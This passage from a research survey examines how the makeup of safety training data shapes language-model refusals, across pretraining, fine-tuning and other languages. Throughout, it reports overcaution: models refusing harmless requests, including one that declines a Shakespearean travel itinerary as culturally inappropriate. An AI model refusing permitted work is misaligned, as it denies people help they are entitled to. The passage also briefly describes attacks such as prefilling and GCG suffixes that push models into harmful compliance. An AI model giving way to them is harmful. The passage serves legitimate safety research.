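In one check, the researchers blanked out the words of a prompt one at a time and measured how much the model's uncertainty about its first token changed. In the model trained on both parts, the prediction depended mainly on risky words in 48 of 79 XSTest prompts and on words with little meaning in another 24. In the reasons-only model, it depended on meaningful parts of the request in 78 of the 79. People sorted the words into these groups by hand, which leaves some room for judgment, but the difference is very large.

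Kim and Kim also put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason in the safety examples. Although the phrase isn't a refusal, Llama then answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest prompts, down from 71% without it and close to the 39% it answered with a real refusal sentence. The other models' answer rates fell by 11 to 20 points. Only the safety examples contained the phrase, so the models presumably learned to start cautious answers with it, much as they do with an apology.

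Varying the refusal sentence only partly fixed false refusals, which suggests that the wording of a refusal matters as well as its repetition. With 15 different phrasings, Llama answered 55% of the harmless prompts, about halfway between the version with a standard refusal sentence and the version without one. Gemma didn't improve, and Mistral's compliance with AdvBench requests rose from 1% to 10%.

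The most direct test of the shortcut added the refusal sentence only to the roughly 51 answers whose prompts contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", Llama's rate of answering harmless prompts about shooting, such as shooting photos or goals, fell from 88% to 72%. For "steal" the rate fell from 64% to 52%, and for "kill" it fell only from 82% to 76%, or three prompts out of 50. The rate for harmless prompts about money fell from 60% to 42% even when the chosen word was something else. The effect is probably real, since the rate for each word fell most when that word was the chosen one, but the test sets are too small to measure its size well.

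Length is a less likely explanation for the difference. The reasons averaged 361 characters and the refusal sentences 89, so the reasons-only model had more text to learn from. But after training on only the first sentence of each reason, about 98 characters, Llama still answered 74% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 48% after training on the refusal sentences.

### Harmless wording inside harmful prompts

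Training on refusals to harmful prompts also teaches a model to associate refusal with the harmless parts of those prompts. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these parts refusal triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They give the example of a user who wants help making a fake testimonial video. Most of the request is harmless, including asking for help, making a video and endorsing a product.

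To find these triggers, they had GPT-4o strip the harmful intent from each harmful training prompt and keep the rest. For instance, "break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents" became a request to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B that someone had altered to refuse very little, using the loss

$$L = \alpha\sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(x, \text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(x, \text{help})$$

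where ℓ is the ordinary loss on one example and α sets how much weight the refusals get.

The model refused 4% of the cleaned-up prompts before training and 71% after training with α at 0.2. GPT-4o also rewrote these prompts at three increasing distances from the originals, and the model refused 71%, 64% and 45% of them, respectively. The closer a harmless prompt was to a harmful training prompt, the more likely the model was to refuse it. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' account of false refusals, which also rests on similarity between prompts. It is also compatible with Kim and Kim's findings, since a shortcut needs both a cue in the prompt and a predictable answer to attach it to.

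The proposed fix is to put the cleaned-up prompts back into training, paired with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of these pairs with about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, keeping the harmful examples the same. Koala contains general user questions, GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and HEx-PHI contains harmful requests.

| | Before training | With 22,000 Alpaca examples | With 248 matched examples |
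| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals, hard subset of OR-Bench | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Refusals, Koala | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refusals, GSM8K | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmful compliance, SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Harmful compliance, HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

This comparison probably exaggerates how much more efficient the matched examples are, because something in the setup made the Alpaca run fail badly. A model that has just trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions should not refuse 96% of math problems, and Bianchi and colleagues saw nothing similar when they used 20,000 Alpaca examples.

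A smaller comparison is more convincing because it varies only how closely the harmless examples match the harmful ones. Replacing the closely matched prompts with the two more distant rewrites raised refusals on Koala from 21% to 55% and 60%, while harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench fell from 8% to about 4%. Close matches reduce false refusals much more than distant ones, but they also make the model comply with slightly more harmful requests. All of these figures come from keyword matching.

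### Reflecting before refusing

In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce false refusals by adding a short reflection on the request before the stock refusal. They trained 15 base models on 1,800 Alpaca examples and 200 harmful prompts, with and without the reflections.

The share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama-2-70B answered rose from 64% to 96% with reflections written by GPT-4. The model complied with none of the harmful XSTest prompts and 1% of the MaliciousInstruct requests, the same as without reflections. Reflections that each base model wrote for itself worked less well. Larger models within a family tended to gain more, perhaps because they reason better about what a prompt means.

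In another test, on Llama-2-7B, Si and colleagues varied how many of the 200 refusals included a reflection, from none to all. False refusals became steadily rarer as that share rose. When half included one, the model gave a hybrid answer to the question about killing a Python process, advising against it and suggesting a restart of the computer. Such answers are hard to score. Si and colleagues scored answers partly by matching phrases, while the strict judge that Kim and Kim used would count this one as a refusal, so the 96% may be too high.

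The two studies' results are consistent. A reflection moves the refusal sentence away from the start of the answer, and that change alone took Llama-3.1-8B from 39% to 60% in Kim and Kim's experiment. A reflection also restates what the user is asking for, as the most successful reasons did.

Two studies disagree on whether a prompt can reduce false refusals without new training data. Si and colleagues asked Meta's finished Llama-2-7B chat model to explain each question before answering it, which raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered from 84% to 94%. Kim and Kim added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts for their own models and found no systematic improvement. The results could differ because Kim and Kim's phrase doesn't ask the model to interpret the question, or because their models had far less training.

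### Harmless counter-examples

Even with better answers, the training data still has no examples of requests that look harmful but deserve help. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of what such examples do. They started with two models that Meta had already trained to refuse, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

The researchers gave each model 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and collected 64 answers to each prompt. Three safety classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful, and a prompt's difficulty score was the share of its answers that were. The researchers dropped prompts that never drew a harmful answer, because the model had nothing to learn from them, and prompts that always did, because they left no safe answer to train on. For the 8B model, this left 2,388 prompts, each paired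 with one of the model's own safe answers.

The team then trained on either the hardest half of these prompts or a random half. In the mixed versions, they alternated each harmful prompt with a harmless one that was worded like a jailbreak and paired with a helpful answer. As a control, they trained on the same number of plain harmless prompts. The table shows the results for the 8B model. The last two columns show average refusals on the WildGuardMix test set and, for disguised prompts, the WildJailbreak test set as well.

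| Training data | Compliance, disguised harmful (WildJailbreak) | Refusals, disguised harmless | Refusals, plain harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.5% | 21.3% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless only | 12.8% | 30.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest harmful | 2.1% | 82.1% | 32.0% |
| Random harmful | 3.1% | 76.5% | 35.7% |
| Hardest harmful plus disguised harmless | 5.1% | 50.1% | 14.3% |
| Random harmful plus disguised harmless | 7.9% | 34.9% | 16.7% |

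Training only on disguised harmful prompts raised refusals on the two sets of disguised harmless prompts from 20–22% to 74–84%. The 3B model reached 90–94%. On the 8B model, the control run changed these figures by only eight to ten points, so most of the increase came from the harmful examples rather than from fine-tuning in general.

Mixing in the harmless prompts reduced refusals on the two sets to 30–51% for the 8B model and 52–72% for the 3B model. It also raised compliance with the disguised harmful requests by two to six percentage points. On the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, the 8B model lost nearly all of its earlier improvement. It complied with 3.2% of them before any training, and the versions trained on the mixed data complied with 2.9% and 4.4%.

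*WildTeaming at Scale* removed nearly all false refusals with a similar remedy. Its training set had 100,000 harmless safety examples in addition to general data, while the mixed versions from Gupta and colleagues had about 1,200 harmless prompts and no general data. The models and tests also differed, but the remedy seems to need enough harmless examples to work well.

With the harmless prompts mixed in, training on the hardest half of the prompts instead of a random half reduced harmful compliance from 7.9% to 5.1% but noticeably increased false refusals. A developer could get a similar trade-off by changing the balance of harmful and harmless examples, which takes much less work than generating 64 answers to every prompt.

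Lu and colleagues used far fewer examples, adding 250 harmless XSTest prompts with helpful answers to their usual mix of general examples and refusals. This raised the share of harmless prompts that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 66% to 74% on XSTest and from 34% to 53% on OR-Bench, but lowered it from 87% to 85% on OKTest. Llama-3-8B gained five points on XSTest and did not improve on OR-Bench. The XSTest gains are disappointing, since the models had trained on those same prompts.

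The same 250 prompts reduced false refusals more when Lu and colleagues used them in a separate contrastive stage before instruction tuning. This stage trained the earlier layers of the network to represent harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes differently, using 500 additional harmful prompts and no refusals. The usual safety training followed. Both models then answered 93% of the harmless XSTest prompts. On OR-Bench, which was not used in training, Qwen reached 71% and Llama 85%. Safety fell by one or two points compared with the original mix, and Llama also lost six points on a science quiz.

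### Safety data that makes a model less safe

Safety data with a poor mix of examples can also fail at its main purpose. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three released chat models on seven tasks, including math, medical questions and translation. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 per task. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over the seven tasks, for different ways of choosing those safety examples from two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis.

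| Safety examples added | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, selected | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |
| Aegis, longest answers | 53.7% | 57.3% | 83.1% |

Training on a hundred random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled Llama's attack success rate. The dataset contains harmful answers as well as safe ones, including one that begins to explain how to slip an insect into someone's food. A developer who samples from such a dataset without reading the answers is partly training the model to comply with harmful requests. The poor result with the longest Aegis answers may have the same cause, since a long answer to a harmful request is more likely to contain help.

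The selection method looks for examples that supply what the model lacks. It starts with 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers and averages the model's internal representations of each group, layer by layer. Any prompt and answer *d* then gets a refusal score,

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h_l(d), C_{r,l}) - \cos(h_l(d), C_{c,l})\right]$$

where *h<sub>l</sub>* is the representation at layer *l* of *L* layers, *C<sub>r,l</sub>* and *C<sub>c,l</sub>* are the averages for refusals and for harmful answers, and cos measures how closely two representations point in the same direction. The method scores the dataset's answer and the model's own answer to the same prompt, subtracts the second score from the first, and keeps the examples with the largest difference. These are prompts that the model handles badly and the dataset handles well.

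Much of the full method's gain over random sampling probably comes from filtering the data to keep only refusals of harmful prompts. A simpler method in the comparison also filtered for refusals, but then only balanced them by type of harm. With Aegis, Llama's rate was 6.0% under the simpler method, compared with 7.5% for random examples and 4.3% for the full method. With BeaverTails, the simpler method's rate was 27.9%, far better than the 59.2% for random examples but still worse than adding no examples.

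Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also varied the proportion of safety data while training on math problems. More BeaverTails data made the models less safe, as the table suggests. A small amount of Aegis data sharply reduced harmful compliance, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The researchers suggest that the examples covered too few kinds of harm, so the models overfitted to those and learned less about the rest. This is plausible, but they did not test it by adding the same amount of broader data. The safer models in this experiment also generally refused more of the harmless XSTest prompts.

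### Amount or composition

False refusals rise with the amount of safety data in some experiments and stay flat in others. Kim and Kim varied both the content and the number of safety examples, repeating their comparison with up to 2,048 safety examples and the same 1,024 general ones. The table shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that two of the models answered.

| Safety examples | Safety share | Llama, sentence alone | Llama, sentence and reason | Llama, reason alone | Qwen, sentence alone | Qwen, sentence and reason | Qwen, reason alone |
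| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 20% | 48% | 39% | 71% | 31% | 37% | 65% |
| 512 | 33% | 32% | 37% | 75% | 28% | 39% | 66% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 24% | 36% | 71% | 24% | 36% | 55% |
| 2,048 | 67% | 16% | 35% | 70% | 20% | 34% | 54% |

When the safety examples contained only refusal sentences, using eight times as many cut the share of harmless prompts that Llama answered from 48% to 16%. When they contained only reasons, the same increase made almost no difference to Llama, even though safety examples then outnumbered general ones two to one. For the reasons-only versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, the share answered fell by 7 to 11 points. But on all four models, training on 2,048 reasons caused fewer false refusals than training on 256 answers that began with the refusal sentence.

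So false refusals depend mainly on the composition of the safety data, and adding more data with a bad composition increases them. The WildJailbreak series fits this, since half of its safety examples were harmless and its rate of false refusals stayed flat. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had far more safety training than any of these models, and it answered 85% of the harmless XSTest prompts under the same strict judge.

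Better answers make up for a lack of examples less well on safety itself than on false refusals. On plain requests like those in AdvBench, 256 examples of any kind were enough and left almost no room for improvement. On the WildJailbreak test, Llama still complied with 17% of requests after training on reasons alone, compared with 19% when the refusal sentence came first. Rewriting the answers to plain requests doesn't expose the model to new ways of disguising a harmful request.

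Refusing plain harmful requests may take even less safety data. Kim and Kim did not fine-tune the Llama-3.1-8B base model. They only prompted it with a general instruction to be safe and five worked examples, three of which answered a harmful request with a reason. The model complied with 6% of the requests in both AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. It answered 81% of the harmless XSTest prompts, more than it did after training on 256 ordinary reasons. Five examples could hardly have taught the model what is harmful, so it must have learned most of that in pretraining.

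## Experiments on what pretraining contributes

The usual explanation for why so few safety examples can work is that a base model has already learned from pretraining what fraud and violence look like and how people decline to help with them. The examples then mostly select a behavior the model could already produce, which should take much less data than teaching that behavior from scratch.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

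*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general form of this explanation, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model gains almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested how much pretraining contributes by tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples. Three quarters came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the others. The resulting model, LIMA, had no preference tuning, but people rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of 300 test prompts.

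Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training prompts were toxic or malicious. The team wrote answers that declined all or part of each request and explained why. LIMA answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, including six of the ten with malicious intent. For example, it refused to give a celebrity's address, but was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the malicious intent was only implied.

This is much better evidence about style than about safety. Zhou and colleagues did not train a version without the 13 examples, so we can't tell how many of the safe answers resulted from them. They also tested only ten malicious prompts, and a model that fails on four of them would not be safe enough for most developers.

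Li and Kim (2024) argue in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* that safety is an even simpler case, and that safety training only teaches the model to choose between complying with a request and refusing it, and gives it a few standard refusals to fall back on.

As part of their evidence, they compared the model's internal activity on a harmful request alone with its activity when the request came with the start of a refusal or the start of a compliant answer. In safety-trained models, the activity on the request alone was closer to the refusal case. They also pruned the models, removing parts of the network to see what stops working, and found that safety depends on a small fraction of the neurons.

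*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) also reports that few neurons are responsible for safety, but it finds that they overlap heavily with the neurons responsible for helpfulness. Refusal may therefore be less of a separate mechanism than Li and Kim suggest. Both studies are weak evidence about pretraining, because finding that a small part of a trained model controls refusal doesn't show how much of the underlying knowledge was there before safety training.

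The hypothesis probably fits plain requests better than disguised ones. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* describes a way to isolate the part of alignment that only changes the final choice of tokens. This part accounted for much of the improvement in safety, but tasks that require reasoning or understanding of context still relied on deeper changes. Recognizing a harmful aim inside a jailbreak is such a task. In the later paper *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, Li and Kim (2025) attribute models' weakness against attacks partly to the assumption that models will learn the safety decision implicitly during ordinary training.

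### Learning to refuse without seeing any requests

A more direct test is to leave the harmful requests out of the training data. If the model still learns when to refuse, some of its understanding of those requests must come from elsewhere. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) does this with a method called response tuning, which trains the model only on answers, each preceded by a marker for the start of the assistant's answer. Requests appear only during testing.

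The researchers combined 1,000 answers from one of three general datasets (Alpaca, Dolly or LIMA) with 100, 200 or 500 refusals from the dataset by Bianchi and colleagues. They trained some copies of each base model on the answers alone and, for comparison, other copies on the same answers paired with their requests. Another language model then judged whether each answer from the trained models was a refusal.

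The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests, averaged over four test sets and the three general datasets.

| Base model | Training data | No refusals added | 100 added | 200 added | 500 added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Requests and answers | 29% | 80% | 86% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answers only | 40% | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Requests and answers | 30% | 82% | 86% | 88% |
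| Gemma-2-9B | Answers only | 28% | 51% | 57% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | Requests and answers | 19% | 80% | 76% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | Answers only | 21% | 43% | 37% | 43% |

After training on 1,500 answers, 500 of them refusals, the Llama model refused 88% of the unsafe XSTest prompts and 25% of the harmless ones. If it had been refusing at random, it would have refused about a third of both kinds of prompt. No training example showed which requests to refuse, so this is good evidence that the base model could already match refusals to suitable requests.

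However, the refusals contained some of the missing information. Many gave a reason, such as that the assistant cannot help with violence toward animals. A model trained on that sentence learns that it should refuse to help with violence toward animals, even without seeing a request. It still has to recognize such a request, but the experiment doesn't show that pretraining supplied the whole safety policy. Training only on refusals that gave no reason would have tested this better.

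Including the requests in the training data also helped. For all three models in the table, 100 refusals with their requests worked better than 500 without them. Mistral-7B had the widest gap, at 80% compared with 43%. When the general data was Alpaca, a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, refused 90% of harmful requests after training on 500 refusals paired with requests and 45% after training on 500 refusals alone. Pretraining may therefore supply the ability to recognize harm, while paired examples make the model use it reliably.

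The models trained without added refusals declined 19% to 40% of the harmful requests. Some of these answers may not have been real refusals, since the judge counted any answer that didn't try to provide the requested information as a refusal. The general data may also have contained a few refusals, and LIMA certainly did. With all 1,000 LIMA examples, including the 13 about safety, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 26% of harmful requests. This suggests that the 13 examples weren't responsible for most of the safe answers in the original LIMA test, although the two tests used different models and prompts.

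An and colleagues also tried the idea without any training. They gave two base models a prompt with three ordinary answers and one refusal, but without the corresponding requests. On tests that covered both ordinary and unsafe instructions, the models scored about as well as when the prompt included the requests. However, both prompts also told the model not to write anything harmful, so the refusal was not the only guidance on safety.

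### Adding safety to the pretraining text

If pretraining contributes this much, changing the pretraining text should change how a model responds to the same tuning. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1.7-billion-parameter models. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had language models rewrite harmful passages to explain the context and the risks. They also turned the worst passages into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request, and then into moral lessons written like ordinary web pages. Finally, they inserted a warning tag at random points in the harmful text that remained.

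Base models often ignore questions, so the team tested them with harmful requests rewritten as text to continue. The standard base model produced harmful text 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained one. Both models then went through nearly the same instruction tuning, which included WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix data, and the success rate of harmful requests fell to almost zero for both.

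The fourfold difference between the base models disappeared on these tests once both had been tuned on plenty of safety examples. The experiment leaves open whether the safety-pretrained model would have needed fewer of them. To find out, the team would have had to repeat the tuning on each base model with, say, 100, 500 and 2,000 safety examples.

The difference reappeared when the team fine-tuned both models on grade-school mathematics. Harmful requests then succeeded 38.8% of the time with the standard model and 8.4% with the safety-pretrained one. The team used the same test to compare the components of the pretraining text.

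| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | about 8% |

Removing harmful text did not help, and may have hurt. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. The result fits the idea that refusal depends on knowledge of harm from pretraining, although a five-point difference is not strong evidence. The warning tags may explain only part of the result in the last row, because they are used with a method of choosing tokens that avoids text likely to lead to a tag.

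Filtering can also fail because a model can work out harmful information from harmless text. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using invented drugs and effects. They removed every statement about which drug to use to cause a harmful effect, but kept warnings that a particular drug has that effect. After being trained to refuse, the model still gave the correct harmful answer in 30.6% of cases when an attacker supplied the first word of its response. Removing all mention of harmful effects nearly stopped this, but also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 73% to 54%.

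### Safety judgments inside the text

Li and colleagues instead tried to train a model to check its own output. They divided 100 billion tokens of web text into segments of up to 100 words. A small safety classifier labeled each segment "Safe" or "Unsafe", with the type of harm, and they inserted these labels, which they call safety reflections, after the segments. An unsafe label came with a marker that ends the text, so the model learned to stop there.

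Before instruction tuning, the standard 1.7-billion-parameter model produced harmful text in 9.89% of tests. The rate was 2.92% for the model pretrained with safety reflections, and 1.01% when each reflection also included a short hint about how one segment led to the next. The models pretrained with reflections had learned to judge and interrupt their own text, which is not quite the same as learning to refuse a request.

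For the main comparison after tuning, the team also put reflections in the tuning data, so those results combine the effects of two changes. A smaller comparison separates them. The table shows how often models complied under two attacks. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first few characters of the model's answer. GCG searches for a string of odd text that, when added to the request, makes the model comply.

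| Reflections in pretraining | Reflections in tuning | Compliance, prefilling | Compliance, GCG (AdvBench) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% | 1.6% |

With ordinary tuning, reflections in pretraining did not help, and the GCG result was much worse. They helped only when the tuning data also contained reflections, and even then most of the improvement came from the tuning data. This weighs against the hope that safer pretraining will make the choice of safety examples less important. The tuning examples still have to bring out what the model learned in pretraining, and here they had to use the same format.

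Adding reflections to pretraining did help the model recognize unsafe answers. In a separate test, the model with reflections in both stages recognized 91% of them, compared with 80% for the model with reflections only in tuning. Li and colleagues think this is because pretraining text covers many more situations than a safety dataset can. The difference shrank as model size increased, up to 4 billion parameters, so a large model may have less need for reflections in pretraining.

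### The last stretch of pretraining

The cleanest comparison changes only a small part of pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) made six copies of OLMo 2 1B after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and trained each on another 500 million tokens. Each copy received a different kind of text: ordinary web text, web text filtered differently, writing about norms and AI behavior, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

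All six copies then received the same instruction tuning on 100,000 examples, including some refusals. Afterward, their scores for refusal rate, general ability and instruction following were within about one point of each other. From these results alone, a developer would conclude that the last stretch of pretraining made no difference.

The team then applied DPO to every copy, using 60,000 pairs of answers chosen for general helpfulness. The table shows by how many percentage points this lowered the refusal rates of the web-text and safety-text copies, averaged over three runs.

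| Harmful requests | Web text last | Safety text last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Safety text reduced the loss by about a quarter. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task had a similar effect. It lowered refusal by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 points in the safety-text copy, although both learned the task equally well. So two models trained on the same safety examples can refuse equally often, but one can lose much more of that refusal behavior in later training.

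The writing about norms contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so familiarity with refusal phrases does not seem to explain the safety text's effect. That effect also depended on order. When the team trained on both safety text and filtered web text, DPO lowered refusal on the XSTest prompts by 34.8 points if the safety text came last and by 50.7 points if it came first.

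The effect may not matter much for a fully pretrained model. When the team added the same 500 million tokens to a version that had already seen 504 billion, the average benefit fell from 9.1 points to 3.0, and results varied enough between runs that it could have been zero. After 4 trillion tokens, the benefit was about 0.5 points. The added safety text equaled about 1% of the earlier pretraining where the benefit was 9.1 points, and 0.01% where it was 0.5. If the benefit depends on this share, reaching even 0.1% after 4 trillion tokens would take about 4 billion tokens of safety text. By comparison, 500 refusals of 40 tokens each contain only 20,000 tokens.

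### Costs in false refusals and ability

The copy of OLMo 2 that ended pretraining on safety text also refused more harmless prompts on the hard part of OR-Bench. When a classifier scored the answers for harmfulness rather than refusal, this copy and the web-text copy differed little or not at all. Much of the protected behavior therefore seems to be a general tendency to refuse. The safety text also lowered the average score on four tests of general ability by about 0.9 points.

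Evidence conflicts on whether Safety Pretraining increases false refusals. Maini and colleagues found no increase on 300 harmless prompts about sensitive topics, although they mention a modest drawback in their introduction. When Li and colleagues tested the released model, SafeLM, on 300 ordinary requests, it answered 88.7% helpfully, compared with 93.7% for their own standard model. SafeLM refused to write a Shakespearean-style itinerary for a trip to Japan because this was not "culturally appropriate".

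SafeLM also scored 13% on IFEval, a test of precise instruction following, while the standard model scored 27%. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to false refusals, but the tuning data is at least as likely a cause. They tuned the standard model, but not SafeLM, on part of the Tülu 3 mix, which contains examples written to teach precise instruction following.

Safety reflections reduced performance less in the same tests. The model with reflections answered 96.0% of the ordinary requests helpfully, slightly more than the standard model, and averaged 46.8% on six tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with the standard model's 47.6%. But ordinary requests rarely provoke false refusals, so the 96.0% figure is little evidence of how the model handles harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

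### Base models are not neutral starting points

The pretraining data of recent base models probably includes refusals in the standard assistant style, because people post chatbot conversations online. Experiments that count safety examples usually ignore these refusals. A few hundred safety examples might be enough only because the pretraining data already contained many more. None of these studies measured how many refusals were in their base models' pretraining data.

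An and colleagues checked for a related problem, whether their base models had trained on conversations in a chatbot format. Before tuning, the base models gave acceptable answers to at most 6% of ordinary instructions, which suggests that their pretraining data included few or no such conversations. The team also repeated its core test on OLMo-7B, whose developers report that its pretraining data contained none. Neither check would detect a refusal copied into a blog post.

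Results from older models suggest that ChatGPT refusals in pretraining text are not essential for safety tuning to work with few examples. Meta released the original LLaMA in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT appeared, so its pretraining text can hardly have contained many of them. Bianchi and colleagues still made it much less harmful with 500 to 1,000 safety examples. Refusals in newer web text may lower the number needed.

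Developers also add other material to pretraining, such as the instruction data Ai2 gave Olmo 3's base model. The standard base models in the two 1.7-billion-parameter experiments had the same basic architecture and both trained on educational web pages, but one produced harmful text in 44% of JB-Completions tests and the other in 9.89%. The two teams may have judged the answers differently.

The number of examples needed can vary with the base model, even with the same tuning data and the same judge. In the response-tuning experiment, Llama-3.1-8B reached a refusal rate of 55% after tuning on 100 refusals without requests, while Mistral-7B reached only 43% after tuning on 500.

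## How far refusals carry over to other topics, languages and tool use

No safety dataset can contain every harmful request, so a model has to learn to refuse harmful requests unlike its examples. Models do this unevenly even in English chat. Refusals learned from questions worked less well on instructions, and learning to refuse plain requests hardly protected against disguised ones. A released model also receives requests on topics and in languages that its safety data may not cover at all, and it may have access to tools. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey of 144 safety datasets, 113 of them entirely in English.

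### Other topics

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case by training a model to refuse requests on a single topic. They wanted it to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda, but still answer factual questions about politics. A program divided politics into subtopics and wrote about 40,000 manipulative requests from the viewpoints of 38 invented personas. The team generated the refusals by instructing Qwen3-8B, the model they planned to train, to refuse these requests. It first failed on 20% of the prompts in one version of the dataset, so they retried those with stronger instructions until only 0.2% still failed.

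They then trained Qwen3-8B on these refusals alone, without general data or harmless requests. The table shows the results after four passes. "Other harms" is the average over HarmBench, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests.

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals, political manipulation | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe answers, other harms | 26.3% | 0.14% |
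| False refusals, XSTest | 2.0% | 74.0% |

Much of the improvement on other harms looks like a general tendency to refuse, since a model that refused everything would score 0% on the middle row. The trained model was a little more selective than that and still answered a quarter of the harmless XSTest prompts. Before training, it had already answered about three quarters of the requests involving other harms safely, so it didn't have to learn about those harms from political examples.

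Protection against other harms is better tested once the model refuses fewer harmless requests. In another run, López-Ávila and colleagues combined a similar set of political refusals with 5,000 harmless requests and helpful answers. After 12 passes, the model still refused 79.5% of the political requests, and its false refusals on XSTest were down to 13.2%. But it gave unsafe answers to 18.5% of the requests about other harms, not far below the original 26.3%. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned to refuse 79.2% of the political requests, but its unsafe answers on other harms fell only from 58.3% to 45.5%.

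These two runs were longer than the first, and longer training often made the models less safe on other harms, so the harmless examples may not explain the whole difference. Still, both models clearly learned to refuse one topic but became only modestly safer on the other harms.

Training on many topics seems to work much better. ThinkSafe, the recipe the team adapted, used general harmful requests to train the same Qwen model. The trained model's published unsafe rates average 5.6% across the three benchmarks, and its false refusal rate on XSTest is 1.2%. The two test setups may differ slightly, but the untrained model scored almost the same in both.

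Harmless examples can be just as narrow in their effect. López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of political prompts on the same subject, such as a harmless factual question about Australia's border force and a request to argue that its work was malicious. Adding 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the 12-pass run cut false refusals on similar held-out prompts from 53.0% to 4.6%. The false refusal rate on XSTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, stayed at 13.2%.

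### From English to other languages

Models can be much less safe outside English. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of AdvBench requests in English, 12.5% in Chinese and 48.6% in Swahili.

English safety data may still help, because refusals in different languages partly depend on the same parts of the network. Miao and colleagues looked for connections between neurons that were active when a model refused, and found that English shared a small number of them with each of the other languages. Disabling these shared connections in Qwen3-8B raised its average unsafe rate in other languages from 32.5% to 91.7%, while disabling the same number of random connections had almost no effect.

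Krasnodębska and colleagues tested how far English training carries over to other languages. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 that had lost most of their refusal behavior through earlier modification, and trained them using DPO with either 2,889 English pairs or the same number in each of 12 European languages. The preferred answer in every pair was a refusal. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers in English and, on average, in the six languages with less training text (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

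| Training pairs | 8B, English | 8B, six languages | 70B, English | 70B, six languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.7% | 59.0% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 2,889, English only | 0.9% | 3.3% | 0.05% | 9.1% |
| 34,668, 12 languages | 1.2% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

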